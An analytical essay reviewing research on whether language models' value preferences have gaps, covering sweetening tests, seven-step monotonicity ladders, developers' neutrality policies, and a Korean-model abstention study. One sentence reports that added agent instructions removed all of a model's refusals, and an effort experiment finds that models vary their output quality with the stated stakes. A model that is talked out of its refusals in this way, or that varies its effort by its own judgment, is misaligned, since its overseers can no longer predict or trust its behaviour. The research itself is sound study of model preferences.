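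A person can have conflicting priorities without having a gap in her preferences. Most people can weigh such priorities, as they do when they choose between a cheap flight and a convenient one, and someone who finds that they balance exactly is indifferent. Researchers can still use conflict to decide where to look for gaps. They could ask a model which of two outcomes is better on each relevant consideration, then run the sweetening test on pairs where its answers conflict strongly. Pairs on which no consideration favours either side would make good controls.

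Flanigan and Si also point out that some answers stay unclear however well the two options are described, because some priorities concern a decision rule as a whole. Someone who wants harm to fall proportionately on different groups can't say whom to spare in one case without knowing what the rule does in the others. If she answers "it depends", the context she lacks is about those other cases. Sweetening could make her answer look like a gap, because a small improvement to one option needn't change what fairness across all the cases requires. The same may apply when a model must choose between saving people from two countries.

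Flanigan and Si simulated a learning system that assumes people resolve indecision in one way when they actually resolve it in another, for instance at random, with a bias, or by their most important priority. The system's estimates became much worse on some measures and slightly worse on others. When the simulated people could report indecision, the system needed considerably fewer questions to learn their preferences. Even a single "undecided" answer that covered both conflict and indifference helped. But a measure of completeness would need separate answers for the two.

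### Seven-step ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested on a large scale how language models respond to improved options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer a better version of A to B. To test whether models are coherent in this way, they looked for choices that move in the wrong direction when an option improves.

*Incoherent Values?* started from the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write weaker and stronger versions of each suitable one to form a seven-step ladder with the original in the middle. In one ladder, the original is "A human is happy for ten minutes". The bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top step is ten minutes of happiness more intense than anything the person has ever felt. GPT-5.5 then checked 146 ladders, for instance by putting the steps in order without seeing their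 numbers, and 100 passed every check.

Each step then faced 30 fixed comparison statements, such as one in which an alligator escapes death. Ajayi and colleagues asked about every pair 20 times, ten in each order, at a temperature of zero. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of seven choice frequencies. The curve is monotone if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇,

where p₁ is the frequency for the bottom step and p₇ the frequency for the top one. A hundred ladders and 30 statements give 3,000 curves for each model, and the model's score is the share that are monotone.

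When models compared the steps of a ladder with each other, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. Against the outside statements, only 59.5% of their curves were monotone. Six models took the test with reasoning off and on. The table also shows the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend across the steps:

| Model | Monotone, reasoning off | Monotone, reasoning on | Reliable trend, off | Reliable trend, on |
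|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised monotonicity substantially in the GPT-5.4 models and slightly in two others, but lowered it in GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Size had no consistent effect. Mini did better than the larger standard model in both conditions, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with capability.

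A curve can break the monotone pattern without containing a preference cycle, so the low scores don't mean that 40% of the curves contain one. A cycle requires the frequency to fall from above one half to below it. If the frequency drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the model still chooses both steps over the comparison statement most of the time. Many of the failures must be small, because the closest monotone curve fits the observed frequencies very well on average (an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit).

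### What the ladders could reveal about gaps

A flat curve passes the monotonicity test because no step is chosen less often than the one before. A model that always chose the comparison statement, however good the ladder's outcome became, would score 100%. So would a model that always answered "A", because all its frequencies would be 0.5. The test therefore measures one kind of incoherence but doesn't show whether a model can rank the options.

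Flat curves may also account for part of the effect of reasoning. In all six models, turning reasoning on reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend, even where it raised monotonicity. Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest monotonicity of any configuration and the lowest share of curves with a reliable trend, and Ajayi and colleagues remark that its average curves are notably flat. Some of the gain from reasoning may come from models choosing the same side throughout rather than ordering their choices more finely. Counting the monotone curves that rise separately from those that don't would show how much.

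Whether the test counts a gap as coherent depends on how the model answers when it has one. Suppose a model has a gap between a comparison statement and all seven steps of a ladder. If it always answers with the same letter, the curve is flat at 0.5 and counts as coherent. If it picks at random for each of the 20 answers, the frequencies vary around 0.5 and the curve is monotone only about 0.2% of the time, so the same gap would almost always count as incoherence.

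The data might still contain evidence of gaps, most promisingly where the frequency stays near 0.5 over two or more steps of a curve. If the model also chooses the higher of those steps over the lower one in a direct comparison, it meets the conditions of the sweetening test, since it prefers the improvement but the improvement doesn't settle the choice against the outside statement. The steps on these ladders are quite large, so a frequency that stayed near 0.5 across several of them would suggest a wide gap. Narrower gaps could fall between two steps and go unnoticed.

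There may be few such stretches, because Ajayi and colleagues report that the frequencies are mostly close to 0 or 1. Those that exist may be position locks. At a temperature of zero, a model without reasoning gives the same answer on nearly all ten draws in a given order, so a frequency of 0.5 usually means that it gave the same letter in both orders. Looking at the two orders separately would identify these cases.

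With reasoning on, 89% of the curves about life and species were monotone, but only 43% of those about religion and 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training texts contain more real disagreement about religion and personal freedom, and argue that imprecision would have affected every category equally. Several conflicting rankings would fit this pattern, but so would a single ranking that places many of the options in those two categories close together.

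A follow-up experiment could ask about each pair near 0.5 in these categories, except the locked ones, several hundred times at a temperature of 1. It would also need to improve each option in turn, by smaller amounts than the ladders provide, and compare the improved version directly with the original.

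## Does training for neutrality create incompleteness?

Developers train language models to stay neutral on contested questions, so a model that answers "no preference" may only be displaying manners it learned in training. The argument that apparent gaps are an artifact of this training has four premises:

1. Developers train models to be even-handed on questions of value.
2. This training makes models give neutral answers more often.
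3. The same models show a stable ranking when they have to choose.
4. That ranking is what the models prefer.

If all four are true, the neutral answers hide a ranking, and a researcher who counts them as gaps in the model's preferences underestimates completeness. Developers' documents leave little doubt that they train models to be even-handed. The argument also depends on a forced ranking being a preference, which is much harder to show.

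### What developers ask for

OpenAI publishes its rules for how models should behave in the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks models to answer moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by giving context "without taking a stance". One approved reply to a question about affirmative action begins "I don't have any opinions on that". If a user insists that the model pick a side, it may flip an imaginary coin and report the result.

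OpenAI makes some exceptions to neutrality. It wants its models to state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong, and to avoid "false neutrality" on questions where there is no real dispute, such as whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Users and developers can also change the default.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic asks for "professional reticence" about Claude's own opinions on hot-button issues such as abortion. Claude may keep an opinion to itself and still count as honest, but it shouldn't give deliberately vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy, which Anthropic calls "epistemic cowardice". Companies that build products on Claude can turn off its balanced treatment of controversial topics.

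The two policies would give neutral answers different meanings. In OpenAI's sample reply, the model says it has no opinion, while Anthropic's policy of reticence allows the model to have an opinion and not share it. A Claude model that had a preference and followed the constitution exactly could reply "I'd rather not say", but not "I have no preference", because that would be false. Offering both answers would therefore help distinguish a withheld preference from the lack of one. Khan et al. and Mahajan et al. offered neutral options, but no option to withhold a view.

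OpenAI also has a fairness rule. In its example, two students, Mike and Maria, hand in the same proof, and the model must give both the same score. A model that learned this rule thoroughly might become indifferent between people who differ only in an irrelevant trait. Training for neutrality could therefore teach a model to keep quiet about a preference, make it indifferent, or leave it neither preferring one option nor indifferent between them. Only the last of these would make its preferences incomplete.

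To train for neutrality, Anthropic has since early 2024 rewarded models for replies that come closer to a list of written character traits (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). One trait describes a model that is generally happy to give opinions, except on topics such as gun control and immigration, where "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". According to Anthropic's *election safeguards update*, system prompts repeat the instructions on neutrality in every conversation on Claude.ai. A researcher who tests a model without that system prompt will see only the effect of the training.

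A model may not behave as its developer intends. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against developers' published rules. When judged by a model from the same company, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's. Both models are old, but their scores are a reason not to treat a developer's policy as a measurement of how its model behaves.

### Does the training produce neutral answers?

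Even-handedness is easy to confuse with giving neutral answers. To measure even-handedness, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair requested the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two replies were equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.5 itself scored 94%, while the other four models ranged from 66% for Llama 4 Maverick to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

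A model can do well on this test without giving any neutral answers if it argues equally well for whichever side the user requests. The two Claude models declined only 5% and 3% of requests. Training a model to be even-handed therefore doesn't have to make it abstain, at least when the user asks for help with a task rather than for the model's opinion.

Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) mentions that OpenAI's own tests found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of the company's earlier models. This suggests that training can change how models handle politics, but it doesn't measure how often they report having no preference.

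Mahajan and colleagues found that rates of neutral answers varied widely between models, but those models differ in many ways besides their training for neutrality. A better experiment would test the same model before and after that training. No published study appears to have measured completeness this way, so the claim that neutrality training creates apparent gaps in preferences rests on indirect evidence.

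### Abstention in a Korean model

Some of that evidence comes from *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, September 2026). Han trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B to write Korean in a different style, with shorter replies and fewer lists. Han wanted to know whether this training, which had nothing to do with neutrality, would change how often the model abstained.

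Han measured this with KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark of social bias. Its ambiguous questions ask about people from different social groups, but the accompanying passage doesn't contain enough information to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". Of the other two answers, one fits a stereotype and the other goes against it.

The original model chose "unknown" on 81.4% of 8,139 ambiguous questions. Han trained copies of it with the same settings and varied the replies that they learned to imitate. The table shows how the share of ambiguous questions that a copy answered, instead of choosing "unknown", differed from the original model's share, in percentage points:

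| Replies used for training | Three training runs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Short, rewritten in the new style | +1.3, +0.5, +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Unedited | −1.4, −1.6, −1.6 | −1.5 |
| Unedited, but cut to the length of the rewritten ones | −0.6, 0.0, −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Short, with hedges and questions kept | −0.6, +1.7, −2.5 | −0.5 |

The rewritten replies made the model slightly readier to answer, and the unedited ones made it less ready. The difference between the two means is 2.3 points, with an uncertainty interval from 1.2 to 3.6. Han couldn't determine which feature of the text was responsible, and the replies that kept their hedges gave very different results from one run to the next. Still, the experiment shows that training can shift the rate of neutral answers without being about neutrality at all. (So can technical changes. When Han stored one of the trained models in a more compressed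 number format, it answered 3.1 points more of the ambiguous questions.)

A later safety stage had a much larger effect. Han trained the restyled model on 2,757 pairs of preferred and rejected replies to scenarios about social groups, and its abstention rate rose from 80.1% to 92.8%. This stage is a closer parallel to neutrality training, and Han recorded the results for each question.

Before the safety stage, the model had picked a side on 1,620 questions. Afterwards it abstained on 995 of these, gave the same answer on 547, and changed sides on 17. The other 61 replies were unreadable. This pattern fits the view that neutrality is politeness learned in training, because the training often replaced answers with abstentions but rarely reversed them.

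Han rightly declines to draw conclusions about what the model "latently prefers". The training may have only stopped the model from expressing its lean on those 995 questions, or it may have weakened the lean itself. Removing the "unknown" option and asking both versions of the model to choose would help distinguish these possibilities. If they still chose alike on the 995 questions, the lean would have survived the training.

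Looking only at the answers that remain can also make the model seem to have become more biased. After the safety stage, the share of answers that fitted a stereotype rose from 86% to 93%, mostly because the training had turned 75% of the answers that went against a stereotype into abstentions, compared with 59% of those that fitted one.

To keep the two effects apart, Han uses a simple identity. Let A be the share of ambiguous questions that the model answers, and L the share of those answers that fit a stereotype. The share of all ambiguous questions that get a stereotyped answer is S = A × L, and its change is

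ΔS = L₀ΔA + A₁ΔL,

where 0 marks the value before training and 1 the value after. Between the original model and the safety-trained one, answering less often lowered S by 9.6 points, and the changed mix of answers raised it by 0.4. The same problem would arise in a study of preferences. If researchers drop neutral answers and compare a model's ranking before and after neutrality training, they are comparing rankings based on different pairs.

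Han also tested whether option order affected abstention. The safety-trained model answered another 1,402 ambiguous questions three times each, with the options rotated so that each appeared in every position. On 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between abstaining and answering because of position alone. It abstained on 92.6% of questions when "unknown" came first and on about 95% when "unknown" came second or third.

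The 7.8% rate is high given that the model picked a side in only about 6% of its replies. Han's figures imply that the model abstained on at least 70% of the questions it ever picked a side on when the options were in some other order. Its apparent neutrality on those questions therefore depended on the order of the options, so researchers who offer a neutral option should rotate it along with the others.

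Han's study supports the artifact argument only up to a point. KoBBQ's questions are about facts that the passage leaves out, so "unknown" is the correct answer whatever the model's preferences. The original Qwen model also seems to have had post-training already, so the study doesn't compare a model before and after post-training. Training can also reduce abstention. Han cites work by Kirichenko and colleagues which found that fine-tuning models for reasoning reduced it by about 24%.

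### Is the forced ranking a preference?

In forced-choice experiments, models often show a ranking on contested questions, whereas their answers would split evenly if they followed OpenAI's coin-flip example. In a recent experiment with seven models, forced choices ranked the lives of people from sub-Saharan Africa far above those of people from Western Europe, and the lives of atheists and Muslims far above those of Christians. It is hard to believe that any developer intended this. Neutrality training evidently doesn't eliminate such rankings when models have to choose.

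In the same experiment, the researchers tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. People usually work harder for what they want, so a ranking that doesn't affect effort is less likely to reflect preferences. The researchers told each model that it was in a competition and that doing well would lead to a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

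The researchers first needed tasks on which a model could do better by trying harder. Urging the models on didn't raise their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so the researchers chose persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese into English. Three AI judges compared the results, and only unanimous verdicts counted.

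No model did reliably better on any task when a highly ranked outcome was at stake. Larger differences in ranking didn't help either, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no improvement over a prompt with no stated outcome. The researchers also tracked 59 features of the texts, such as length and the use of rare words, and counted how many moved in the direction that the judges preferred. Chance would give about half:

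| Change to the prompt | Features that moved in the preferred direction |
|---|---|
| An instruction to make the greatest possible effort | 88.1% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 66.1% |
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 52.5% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.7% |

The first two rows show that the models could have done better. The last row makes it less likely that the models ignored the stated outcomes or dismissed them as fictional, since they wrote worse when success would fund something like a bioweapon. The researchers conclude that forced-choice rankings don't reveal desires that motivate these models. If they are right, the last premise of the artifact argument is false, because the ranking behind the neutral answers isn't a preference in the sense that matters for behaviour.

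But equal effort doesn't prove that a model lacks preferences. A professional translator may care deeply about one client's cause and not at all about another's, and still translate equally well for both. Developers train models to give every user good work, which could keep even real preferences from affecting effort. An agent might also prefer one outcome when it has to choose and still not regard either as its concern.

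Preferences about tasks may also differ from preferences about outcomes in the wider world. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4's choices between tasks agreed well with its choices of which conversations to end, so at least some elicited preferences predict behaviour.

The experiment also provides no evidence that models have gaps in their preferences. It compared outcomes from opposite ends of each ranking, and a gap would be most relevant for pairs on which a model stays neutral. If the forced rankings don't reflect real preferences, the models may have no preferences about these outcomes at all. Neutral answers would then be accurate, but they would apply so widely that it would be odd to call them gaps in an otherwise working set of preferences.

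Research on bias somewhat supports the idea that neutral answers conceal a lean. Before Han trained it, the Qwen model chose "unknown" on four-fifths of the ambiguous questions, but when it picked a side, it picked the stereotyped one 86% of the time. A model with no lean would have picked the stereotyped side about half the time. Han also cites Manduru and Domeniconi, who found that a good bias score can hide what they call "vacuous neutrality", and Contreras, who reports a gap between self-reports and behaviour across 25 models.

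However, a lean that appears under pressure may be only an association. Someone who pictures a man when she hears "surgeon" doesn't necessarily prefer surgeons to be men. A language model learns many such associations from its training text, and some could easily settle a forced choice between two countries. The model would then produce a stable ranking that it doesn't use for anything else.

### Trained neutrality can be real

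The artifact argument, that neutral answers are suspect because they come from training, applies equally to the forced ranking, since everything a model does comes from training. Training therefore can't be what makes the ranking real and the neutral answers fake. People also acquire preferences through upbringing and professional training, and we don't usually discount those preferences for that reason.

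The more important question is how much of the model's behaviour the neutrality governs. A doctor who won't tell her patients how she votes still votes, so she is neutral only in what she says at work. A court clerk who has learned to schedule cases strictly in order of arrival is neutral in choosing which case the judge hears first, and anyone who predicted her decisions from her private sympathies would get them wrong.

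Models increasingly act for their users, so researchers can check which of the two they resemble. Suppose a model answers "no preference" about two charities and then has to divide a budget between them. If it keeps favouring the charity that it ranked higher under forced choice, its neutral answer was like the doctor's silence. If it divides the money evenly or asks the user to decide, its neutrality shapes what it does and is as real as any other disposition it has. (Whether it then has a gap or is indifferent remains open, and a sweetening test could help to decide that.)

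Neutrality also has to be stable to count as incompleteness. Cailloux and Destercke require a preference to survive irrelevant changes in context, and it seems fair to hold a missing preference to the same standard. A model fails that standard if it abstains when "unknown" is the third option but answers when "unknown" is the first.

### Training can also create false completeness

Developers train models to follow instructions as well as to be neutral. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI wants models to follow a chain of command made up of its own rules and the instructions of developers and users. In one example in the Model Spec, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender someone to prevent a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. The approved reply is "Yes", and OpenAI counts a reply about how complex the question is as a violation. Anthropic likewise doesn't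 want Claude to give a "wishy-washy response out of caution when it isn't needed".

A model trained this way will tend to choose when a prompt tells it to choose, whether or not it has a preference. Earlier results fit this. In the experiment by Won and colleagues, adding instructions for an AI agent removed all of Claude Opus 4.8's refusals. The models that Hosseini and colleagues tested usually picked one of two bundles even though the stated preferences didn't rank them.

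One can therefore reverse the artifact argument. Developers train models to follow instructions, which makes them choose more often when told to. On this version, the same models' neutral answers, given when neutrality is allowed, reflect their real attitude, and their apparent completeness is a result of training.

The two arguments have the same form and rely on much the same facts, but they reach opposite conclusions because each assumes that a different format reveals the model's real attitude. The effort experiment is evidence, though somewhat limited, against treating forced rankings as real, and the flips in Han's study are evidence against treating every neutral answer as real. Neither result settles the question, especially since no study has run both tests on the same model and pairs.

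### Predictions that would separate the views

The two views do make different predictions. Those in the table are inferences from the views themselves, and there appears to be no study that has tested them together:

| Observation | If neutrality is manners over a complete ranking | If the model has real gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Where neutral answers occur | Mostly on sensitive topics | Mostly where the options differ in kind |
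| A new persona or answer format | Neutral answers largely vanish | Neutral answers persist wherever the format allows them |
| A small improvement, under forced choice | It tips close choices | It often leaves them close |
| Conduct in tasks | It follows the forced ranking | The model defers, asks, or chooses inconsistently |

Sensitive topics often involve options that differ in kind, such as religious freedom and economic equality, so testing the first prediction requires pairs that separate sensitivity from difference in kind. Researchers could ask a model to compare a life in one country with a life in another, which is a sensitive choice between options of the same kind. They could also ask it to compare a pet parrot with an hour spent on an essay about Hume, which differ in kind but aren't sensitive. If neutral answers reflect trained politeness, they should be common for the first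 pair and rare for the second. If they reflect gaps in the model's preferences, the pattern should be reversed.

GPT-4o's consistent answer of "No preference" about lives in different countries belongs to the first case, so a gap in its preferences is not the most natural explanation. The model could be indifferent, or it could be politely avoiding ranking countries. A researcher could distinguish the two by offering a choice between saving two lives in one country and one in another, with the neutral option still available. An indifferent model should save the two people, while a model that avoids ranking countries might still answer "No preference".

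Changing the persona is not a very reliable test, because a model told to play a committed partisan will answer as a partisan would, which may show only what it knows about partisans. A gentler change is to tell the model that it is free to state its own view or to report that it has none. Researchers could add this instruction because both companies let others adjust their defaults on neutrality. If most neutral answers then disappear, the model was probably withholding its views.

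The instruction might also have pushed the model to state a preference whether or not it had one. To check for this, the researcher could include pairs of identical options. If the model starts to claim preferences between those, it is only complying with the instruction.

The sweetening prediction applies only when the model has to choose. If the model gives neutral answers out of politeness about a topic, slightly improving one option shouldn't change them, because the topic stays the same. A researcher who includes a neutral option in the sweetening test could therefore mistake politeness for a gap in the model's preferences. Forced choice avoids that mistake, but a gap that the model settles by habit may look like a strict preference, so it makes sense to run both versions.

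The most direct way to find out whether neutrality training creates incompleteness would be to take one model, save a copy before the training and another after it, and give both copies the same forced choices and sweetened options. There are three main possibilities:

- The forced choices stay as they were, and only the neutral answers increase. The training has taught the model manners.
- The forced choices move towards an even split, and a small improvement to either option tips them. The training has made the model indifferent.
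- The forced choices move towards an even split, and small improvements that the model clearly values don't tip them. The training has probably created gaps.

The early copy should be one that has already learned to follow instructions. A raw model that has only learned to predict text would be harder to interpret, because it may not treat the prompt as a question about its preferences. Developers have early copies that follow instructions. Outside researchers usually don't, but they could run a small version of the experiment by training an open model for neutrality themselves, much as Han did for style.
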